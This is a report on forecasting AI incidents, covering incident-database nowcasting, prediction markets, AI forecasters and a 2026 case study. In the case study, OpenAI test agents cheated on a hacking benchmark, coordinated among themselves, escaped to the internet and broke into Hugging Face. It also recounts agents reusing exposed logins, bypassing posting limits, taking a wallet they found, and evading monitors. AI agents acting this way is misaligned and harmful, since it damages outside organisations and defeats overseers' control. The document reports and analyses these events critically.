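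The model's forecast of the split by type of risk was less accurate. Malicious use was the only type it forecast to fall, from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, a quarter of its forecast total. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, which would be about 206 of the AI Index's 362. Much of this error probably came from blending in an equal split across the seven types, which pulls the largest type down towards one seventh of the total.

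MIT's categories may also be poorly suited to this purpose. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes among its unsolved questions how to sort past incidents using categories designed for possible future risks.

### Correcting for late reports

Epidemiologists use a method called nowcasting to estimate recent totals before all the reports are in. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (2021), a study of COVID-19 cases in Ohio, describes it as using past reporting patterns and the course of the disease to estimate current counts from partial ones.

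The simplest version divides the number of incidents recorded so far by the share that reporters have normally covered by that time. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the reporting lag for self-driving cars. According to the curve, the share reported within d days is

F(d) = Φ((ln d − 2.84) / 2.59),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half of the incidents have a report within about 17 days, but some take years, so the average lag in the data is 170 days.

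Suppose a database has 12 incidents from a week about three months ago, 10 from a week last month and 8 from a week in the middle of this month.

| Days since the incidents | Recorded so far | Share normally reported by then | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12 | 74% | 16 |
| 30 | 10 | 59% | 17 |
| 14 | 8 | 47% | 17 |

Incidents appear to be becoming rarer in the raw counts, but the corrected counts are flat. The latest estimate is the least certain. Chance variation in a count of 8 is about 3 either way, which becomes about 6 after dividing by 0.47, so the final count could easily be anywhere from 11 to 23.

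The correction works only if the lag stays roughly the same, but the lag varies a lot between types of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median lag of one day. Yet many of the Kosovo deepfakes were at least five months old when editors added them, so the one-day figure probably leaves out much of the delay before an incident enters the database. Editors can also change the lag. Atherton spent part of early 2026 searching Balkan news sites for incidents the database had missed, which a curve fitted to earlier years would not have predicted.

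Nowcasting estimates how many incidents the database will eventually contain, so it also can't account for incidents that never become public. McGregor, who worked on the study of lags, summed up the results at the NIST workshop by saying that nowcasting is possible but "super hard".

A rough nowcast for 2026 shows why. On 21 September, the newest entry listed in *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* was number 1697. The first entry for a 2026 event was number 1328, so editors had added 370 entries starting with that one, but many were for events in earlier years. Atherton's roundup for November to January contains 13 incidents from 2026, and the one for May to July contains 91. If 61% of the other 188 entries were from 2026, as in the May to July roundup, the database had about 220 incidents from 2026.

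At the same point in 2025, the database had roughly 230 incidents from that year, judging by the January count and the pace of additions. That total has since grown by about 75%. The same growth would take the 2026 total from 220 to about 385 by the summer of 2027, compared with the model's forecast of 438. But the figure of 220 depends on a guess about how many of those 188 entries are from 2026. If none are, the estimate for the summer of 2027 would be about 180, and if all are, it would be about 510, so the forecast could still turn out to be right.

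The database has published weekly snapshots since March 2021, which would provide better data for this correction. Comparing them would show how many incidents from each month had been recorded one, six or twelve months later. The model's developers suggest doing this in future work. The snapshots would also allow a fairer backtest, in which each forecast uses only what the database contained at the time.

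### What the totals are good for

Yearly totals are most useful for planning work that depends on the number of reports. An oversight office doesn't need to know whether a rise comes from more harm or more attention, because its staff have to read the reports either way. If each investigator can handle 50 incidents a year, an office that handles every incident in the database would need nine investigators for 438 incidents and eight for 385, so a rough forecast is good enough to plan its hiring.

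The totals don't help a security team decide when to be on guard. At 438 incidents a year, the database would record more than one a day, so a forecast of "an incident this week" would be almost certain to come true. The totals also can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous unless somebody measures how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating the trends in use and in harm separately, and giving no answer when the data are too weak. This seems better than extending a curve, but it describes the past and doesn't predict the future.

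The present data are barely enough to forecast incidents for each developer. Most of the 346 incidents in the January count were recorded without naming a particular AI system. ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Claude, Gemini and Grok in 11 each. Eleven incidents a year is a little under one a month, so if they happen independently, any given month has a 40% chance of having none. A rise to 16 or more the next year would have about a 9% chance even if the underlying rate had not changed. The difference between ChatGPT and Claude is also weak evidence about their relative safety, because ChatGPT has far more users.

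Incidents that happen before deployment matter most for judging a developer, and they are rarer still, at only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker. In the May to July roundup, two of the 148 entries describe a model misbehaving in its developer's own tests. In one, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a security exploit on public websites. Two events are too few to fit a statistical model to, so a forecaster of such incidents has to rely on judgement or on evidence from inside the company.

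More specific counts might eventually help. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has British government funding, collects posts on X about AI systems that deceive users or ignore their instructions. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*. Counts that large could in principle support a monthly forecast for each developer, if the posts name the model. But most of the posts come from programmers, so a popular new coding agent could double the count even if it were no less reliable than its predecessor.

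Developers have the usage figures and internal logs that a better forecast would need. McGregor pointed out at the NIST workshop that these are hard to obtain because a company's safety records can become evidence in a product liability case. Legally required reports may supply some of the missing data, but forecasts for individual developers would also need to include how often people used each model, so that a company with more customers doesn't automatically look more dangerous.

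## Asking forecasters and AI systems about incidents

When there are too few events to fit a curve, the remaining option is to ask people what they expect. Forecasting platforms have asked about AI incidents since at least 2023. Most of their questions have attracted few forecasters, and some were worded so loosely that people were predicting a judge's opinion as much as an event.

### What traders thought an incident was

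The Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident. He wrote that it would probably harm nobody and might consist of a model secretly copying itself to another server. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* was to be resolved according to Toews's own review of the year. By October 2025, 18 people had traded on it and the price was 40%. One trader wrote that they would bet it down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and Toews weren't judging his own prediction. Another user argued that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could count, in which case the first incident had already happened.

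The sceptical trader then wrote a stricter version, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, with 13 options and definitions for most of them. A "serious" incident, for example, had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. In May 2025, after 27 people had traded, the market showed a 47% chance of a serious incident caused by a "misaligned" agent, meaning one that pursued goals its developer and users hadn't intended. Such an incident would count only if somebody demonstrated unambiguously that the AI had acted maliciously and on purpose. A user objected that nothing would ever meet this standard, and that the outcome would reveal more about the person resolving the question than about the question itself.

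The events of 2026 support that objection. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The models pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't intended, but arguably without malice, so a question meant to cover this kind of event could have resolved No.

Questions about companies have the same problem. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* gave a 50% chance for 2026, 37% for 2030 and 16% for 2036. These numbers can fall without contradiction because each covers a separate year, unlike the prices in a deadline ladder. But they are hard to interpret, because a company could dissolve its safety team and move the members into product teams, or keep a "team" of two. *Long list of AI questions* defines a leading lab as one that in the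 past two years has trained a model within two orders of magnitude of the largest training run at the time. That would include a company using a hundredth of the computing power, and small companies seem more likely to have no safety team, so the choice of definition could change the probability more than any news would.

### Rewriting a vague question

Here is one way to make Toews' prediction resolvable, moved to 2027:

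> During 2027, will an AI agent operated by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta enter another organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission and without a person having told the agent to enter it? The answer is Yes if the developer, the affected organisation or a national government agency confirms this publicly by 30 June 2028. Simulated systems don't count, but real systems do, even if the agent entered them during a test and did no damage.

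For 2026, this rule would count the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare but not the OpenAI agent's query to a public chatbot, because anyone may use a public chatbot. The extra six months allow time for a disclosure as slow as the one about Medicare.

The precise version excludes agents run by customers, chatbots that harm their users, and models that deceive their developers without entering anyone's system. It also counts a single guessed password the same as the attack on Hugging Face. After 2026 the answer is probably Yes, so it would be more informative to ask how many such intrusions the companies will confirm.

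The biggest omission is undisclosed incidents. Google knew in July 2026 that its models had entered real companies' systems in three cases, in one of them by guessing passwords. Willison notes that Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. Google said the intrusions didn't warrant disclosure because the models had done no harm and had stopped once they identified the companies as real. Without the newspaper's enquiry, those cases would not have counted under this rule.

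Leaving the decision to an incident database, as a Manifold user suggested, would avoid some arguments but create others. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry written by software, dates the Hugging Face break-in to 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced it. Anyone who used that date to settle a contract with a 21 July deadline would get the wrong answer. Questions about the number of entries are safer. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many healthcare entries the OECD's chart would show from February to May 2026. That leaves almost nothing to argue about, but forecasters are then predicting what the OECD's news monitoring will pick up.

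Some events are visible only inside a company, and questions about them need much longer rules. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?* (2026) concerns models that deliberately do badly on a test. Its rule is several hundred words long, mostly to exclude models that someone told to underperform, and it still requires a lab or one of four named auditors to confirm the case. For questions like this, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a panel that agrees in advance to give a subjective verdict. A panel is probably fairer than a columnist judging his own prediction, but traders would still have to guess its verdict.

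### Why there are few such markets

On Metaculus in June 2026, a question about the highest score on an AI benchmark had 109 forecasters. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed...* (2025), about a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had three forecasters, and *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had two.

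Forecasts can be incoherent when few people take part. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a survey of questions about AI disasters, cites two Manifold markets with fewer than 15 traders each. One gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people, and the other gave a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The second can't be less likely than the first.

Exchanges have little reason to list incident questions because they want trading volume, and an event that may never happen, or may happen in secret, attracts less of it than football. The Asterisk essay counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that monitor risks, with $3.8 billion in trading. The largest group is about geopolitics, where an air strike, for example, is usually public within hours. Incident questions give an advantage to employees who know about an incident before the company discloses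 it, and they are harder to settle. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* said that a year with only borderline events would resolve as "not applicable", so a trader could be right about the event and earn nothing.

Solflare listed one closely related real-money contract, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, at 13% in June 2026. Its rule covers a pause of "any" research, training or development for safety reasons at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI. Two months later, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On a plain reading, this seems to be the kind of pause that traders had considered unlikely.

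The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform that didn't depend on trading, has shut down. It had published 409 questions to 3,433 forecasters, and its forecasts were used in policy research.

### Did anyone see the July break-in coming?

Asterisk argued that markets miss new risks because small stories attract few traders. The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of this, since several questions had described a similar event beforehand.

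Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025) opened on 9 May 2025, 14 months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access...* is a copy of an older Metaculus question and covers the years before 2033. Metaculus' version with a deadline at the end of 2024 was open for one day that December. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* is looser and counts attempts to cause significant harm. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident...* requires a measurable loss of more than $100 million in 2026. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems...* is the strictest, since it requires a deployed system to access a dangerous target and an official body to call the event serious.

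| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside designated environment (Metaculus) | 16 | Median November 2028 (read in November 2025) | Yes, judging by the title |
| Unauthorised access before 2033 (Manifold) | 40 | 88% (April 2025) | Yes |
| Unauthorised access before 2025 (Metaculus) | 29 | 5% (December 2024) | No, too late; resolved No |
| "Rogue AI" by 2029 (Manifold) | 44 | 89% (July 2025) | Arguable |
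| Over $100 million in damage in 2026 (Manifold) | 26 | 25% (May 2026) | Only with losses that large |
| High-risk systems by 2045 (Manifold) | 3 | 61% | Probably not |

So people had asked about this kind of event long before it was news, and most of them expected it eventually. This counts against a strong version of Asterisk's claim, although the essay is about large public exchanges and these platforms use play money or none. (Its author recalls learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020, early enough to cancel a trip.)

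The forecasts were much worse on timing. The 16 Metaculus forecasters put only a 25% chance on the event happening by 8 April 2027. Assuming the same chance on each day from mid-November 2025, that gives about 13% by 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The forecast on the older Metaculus question was 95% for the period before 2033, which the same calculation converts to about 25% by the disclosure date. Neither forecast was foolish, but both cover any AI system attacking anybody, so Hugging Face could hardly have used them to decide when to add safeguards.

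Detection would have shown up as a jump in the probability in June or early July, but all the readings here are from before then. A jump is conceivable because some OpenAI staff knew about suspicious agent activity from 27 June, and a small market can reveal what a few people know. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a question on whether a statement about AI risk would come out before the end of May 2023. Traders without evidence quickly pushed the probability down to 10%, but within hours somebody was buying Yes. The only buyer on the first day was a well-known Manifold user who worked on AI, so other traders didn't assume he had inside information.

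However, that statement was a planned publication, so the case is more like a model release than an accident. The market also had a deadline ten days away, so a tip was worth trading on. An insider has little to gain from trading on a question that runs until 2033 and already stands at 88%. A platform could have detected a break-in only if somebody had thought to ask a question that month with a deadline of a few weeks.

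A question can draw many forecasters and still not cover the incident that occurs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had 67 forecasters, four times as many as the Metaculus question that matched the break-in, but it was about government attacks on critical infrastructure. It closed on 1 July 2026.

On this evidence, Asterisk is right about detection, though partly for a different reason. The platforms had asked about the event, but their questions covered periods of years, so the forecasts didn't show when to worry. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* suggests that tests of hacking ability were more useful. It says that the details would have been hard to predict, but that these tests had led Epoch AI's researchers to expect that models without safeguards could carry out such an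 attack.

### The record on AI questions

Incident questions have produced too few outcomes to score, so the nearest substitute is forecasters' record on AI questions in general. In 2023 Metaculus analysed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. These scores are about 17% and 27% lower (better) than the 0.25 that results from always saying 50%.

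Critics had called the performance close to chance, and Metaculus responded with a simulation that assumed the community's average probabilities were exactly right. The simulation used those probabilities to draw random outcomes for the 64 questions many times. Even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated by assumption, they scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so that score was not good evidence that the community's forecasts were badly calibrated.

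This result is weaker than it may sound. With only 64 questions, a moderately miscalibrated crowd could pass the same test. The simulation also treated the questions as independent, although one unexpected advance in AI can settle several of them. Always forecasting 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. If only 30% of the questions had resolved Yes, forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community.

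Metaculus did better on 88 questions with numerical answers. Its community scored 0.096 on a measure comparable to the Brier score, while treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172. But many of the questions in the analysis were about funding, laws or hardware, and a good record on those is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting accidents.

Later records mostly show forecasters underestimating AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would make their models look dangerous. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics,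 within the year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this forecast among their failures and says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year.

One explanation is that good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when a field is accelerating. Another is that the misses share a single cause. If all AI abilities advance together, one mistake about the pace skews every forecast, and forecasters' record may look normal again in a few years. The break-in is consistent with both explanations.

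Selection may also partly explain this. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier review, found that six of the seven AI date questions resolved by then had resolved early. But 34 others were still open, and among long-range questions, those with early outcomes resolve first. Forecasters can also expect harm too soon. On Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have...* (2023), a question about AI agents causing serious harm, forecasters gave a 75% chance of a report by January 2025. The question was still unresolved ten months after that date.

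### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, sooner than the forecasters expected. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which compares AI models with its community and its paid professionals. The professionals were ahead at the time, and AI was projected to pass them in mid-2027. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer round.

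An AI won the contest on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. The contest is a limited test because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and its questions resolve within four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, had called such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons.

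The other main evidence is ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

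Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn. The reply also raised the more awkward problem that ForecastBench shows its participants the market price. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

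### What copied prices are worth

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a participant would get by simply submitting the price it was shown. ForecastBench converts its adjusted Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets about 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic AI models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
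| Basic AI models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Copying the price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. In a stricter test of 527 forecasters, after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled them out before the analysis, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction, and both then beat the price. The best systems therefore probably add some information beyond the price.

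Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Any competent forecaster would give a probability close to the market price on those questions, so a close match doesn't prove copying.

Someone who wants a second opinion on a market's forecast needs to know whether the AI system copied the market price. Suppose a break-in has a 5% chance, and traders then learn something that raises the price to 20%. If an AI system independently finds different evidence of equal strength, the combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 54%. If it forecasts 20% because it read the price, the right forecast is still 20%, and a reader who counts the copy as confirmation will be badly overconfident. A copied forecast also can't come earlier than the price, and on ForecastBench it would come later because the prices shown are ten days old when forecasts are due.

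AI systems can also influence the price in a small market, so an AI system that later consults the market may be relying partly on another AI's estimate. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...* concerns theft of the numbers that make up a trained model. It had 36 traders, including AI bots, and stood at 41% in May 2026. One bot estimated the chance at 18% and bet 78 units of play money on No, which moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%.

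Most incidents have no market price to copy. The 51.5 in the table suggests that basic models are nearly useless without one, though these models lack the search tools that the better systems use.

### No record on AI developers yet

None of these results shows how well AI systems forecast incidents or releases at AI developers. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but Metaculus' announcement describes no separate score for incidents or releases. ForecastBench groups its questions by source rather than subject. Bots could answer the one-day Metaculus question of December 2024 about unauthorised access, but a single correct "probably not" three weeks before a deadline is too little evidence to judge their accuracy. The question about stolen weights runs until the end of 2026.

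Building a record would be cheap. FutureSearch, whose head wrote the Asterisk essay, charged Astral Codex Ten $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, while one from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. At $8 each, ten questions a month about each of five developers would cost $4,800 a year. The forecasts would not depend on attracting traders, so they could cover the dull questions that exchanges avoid.

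It's less clear that the answers would be good. An AI forecaster that reads public sources would not have seen OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June. It may also share the tendency to underestimate AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would lead to. About a year earlier, they had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a developer released a model. They expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

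## What was visible before known incidents

Forecasters who rely on public sources can foresee an incident only if those sources contain some sign of it beforehand. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for checking whether they do, because OpenAI later published a dated account of what its agents had been doing since April. It is only one case, and people picked out the signs below in hindsight.

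### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

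Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another on a server meant only to supply them with software, and then a way to reach the internet.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce correct flags by cheating,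 but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject those flags.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, and it told the public the day after.

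An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

### Signs before the attack

Public warnings about hacking began at least seven months earlier. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records one that OpenAI issued in December 2025. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* reports that by March 2026 researchers had documented nearly 700 cases of AI agents acting against their users' orders, with a five-fold rise in six months.

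The most relevant public evidence came from system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with new models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which was public by June, includes 24 incidents from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 happened during real use.

The internal signs in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in.

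| Date | Public at the time | Known only inside OpenAI, or recorded in its logs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that its next models may pose a high cybersecurity risk | |
| March 2026 | Researchers report nearly 700 cases of disobedient agents | |
| April | Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 supply 20 of the incidents on METR's list | 20 April: an agent leaves a file on the software server for the first known time |
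| Early May | | 8 May: an agent without internet access tries to break out and fails |
| Mid-May | Agents start posting on a German wiki, but nobody publicly links them to OpenAI | 12 May: first message from one agent to others. 13 May: an agent uses a stranger's exposed login on Hugging Face |
| Late May | | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| June | METR's list of incidents is public | 26 June: agents take administrator control of the software server |
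| Late June | The US government restricts GPT-5.6 over its hacking abilities | 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| Early July | | 4–5 July: the server fails, and staff discover the takeover. 7 July: testing resumes |

Someone who had read everything in the middle column by 1 July could reasonably have expected an agent to break into somebody's computers eventually. Agents were already bypassing restrictions to finish their tasks, and OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records that new models were good enough at hacking for the government to intervene. But nothing in the column pointed to Hugging Face or to the second week of July, and most of METR's public cases pointed to Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so the cards couldn't have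 covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

The right-hand column is much more specific. Two months before the attack, an agent used somebody else's Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. Staff then had three chances to notice the problem. A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the discovery of the server takeover came six days before. Anyone who knew all this by 7 July should have put a high probability on another escape within weeks.

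The column apparently lists more than any one person at OpenAI knew. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July failure weren't aware of the message board or what it meant, although another team had seen it in May. Some of the other entries may have been visible only in logs that nobody had read.

The column also depends on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the outside investigation mainly to 7 to 13 July, so METR did not check that account for the earlier months or examine how staff had responded. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

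The training data contained a possible warning. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often as training continued. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. A rising rate is a better sign than a single odd event because staff could set a threshold for it in advance. But OpenAI measured these rates only after the attack, and it has not said whether they also rose in training runs that led to no incident.

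OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the same attack is a weak test of the system, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI already had a similar tool but extended its monitoring to all training and testing only after the break-in. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, which was public by May, describes a monitor that rated agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their ending.

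### Visible but unrecognised

Some of the agents' activity took place on public websites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes over 15,000 edits that agents reportedly made to a German coding wiki, starting in mid-May. The edits were public, but a reader would have had to work out that AI agents had made them and that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Researchers published the link to OpenAI's agents in September.

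A similar trace was on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of a long-running internal model that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model was working on a public contest whose instructions were to post results to GitHub. It spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions, then posted its results there. Six later record-setting entries in the contest built on its work, so outsiders were unknowingly using the product of an escape. OpenAI published this account on about 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face but a day before it disclosed its own part in that attack.

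OpenAI said it did not announce the wiki incident because the incident resembled cases it had already shared. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw it as another instance of a problem described in the company's research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6. If companies announce only new kinds of misbehaviour, the public record will include the first case of each kind but omit the repeats, which forecasters need to estimate how often misbehaviour occurs.

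### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. They look like an obvious source of early signs, since most happened in May or June. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online and decided was "effectively abandoned".

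None of the 19 was on OpenAI's disclosures page before July, because the company created the page only after the break-in. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of them months after they happened. The four cases it added in October all dated from June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September, so neither OpenAI nor outsiders could have used those three as warnings in July.

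A few of the 19 might have been public in some other form. The earliest dates from January, and the three OpenAI incidents on METR's list were public by June, so the two sets could overlap. But an outsider in early July could have known of only a handful of cases at OpenAI. A reader who saw all 19 in October might easily have assumed that the pattern had been obvious all along.

The cases also can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI gave this warning itself when it published six of them in September (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI chose which cases to publish and hasn't said how many runs it searched to find them.

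### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in and related incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

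In its suit, California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had made public, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

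OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also listed what OpenAI had done since, such as strengthening its safeguards and publishing detailed reports. The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the incident. If every large developer had seen agents escape their restrictions, OpenAI had more reason to expect its own agents to do so.

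OpenAI concedes part of the state's point in its technical report, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI and the state therefore disagree mostly about what a careful company would have done with those signals at the time.

"Foreseeable" also means something different in the lawsuit than it does to a forecaster. California needs to show that OpenAI should have expected this kind of harm and guarded against it, and it can use everything the company knew. A forecaster must give a probability for a particular period, usually from public evidence alone. The Metaculus forecasters whose predictions implied a chance of about 13% by the date of disclosure could have been reasonable even if California is right about OpenAI.

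### How hindsight distorts the list

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a question much like the one in California's suit. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a possible flood, and three quarters said a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Others saw parallel evidence but learned that a flood had occurred, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Instructions meant to reduce the effect of hindsight made no significant difference.

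The table above has the same problem. It includes an agent's use of a stranger's login in May because the July attack also began with exposed logins. If the agents had sabotaged a power company, the same search would have produced a different list, and the May incident would probably have seemed minor.

It also leaves out anything that was reassuring. On 5 and 6 July, for example, staff removed the login that agents had been sharing and blocked the weakness the agents had used to take over the server. OpenAI then told the server software's maker about the flaw. With the known problem fixed, the situation on 7 July may have looked safer to the staff involved than it had in months, but the agents found a different problem.

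To test a warning sign fairly, someone has to define it without reference to the attack and then look for it everywhere, including at times and companies where no attack followed. Suppose the sign is "a developer reports that one of its agents got around an access restriction". Tracking four developers for a year gives 48 developer-months. Suppose the sign appears in 24 of them, and a serious break-in follows six of the 48.

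| | Break-ins after months with the sign | Break-ins after months without it |
|---|---|---|
| A useful sign | 5 of 24 (21%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
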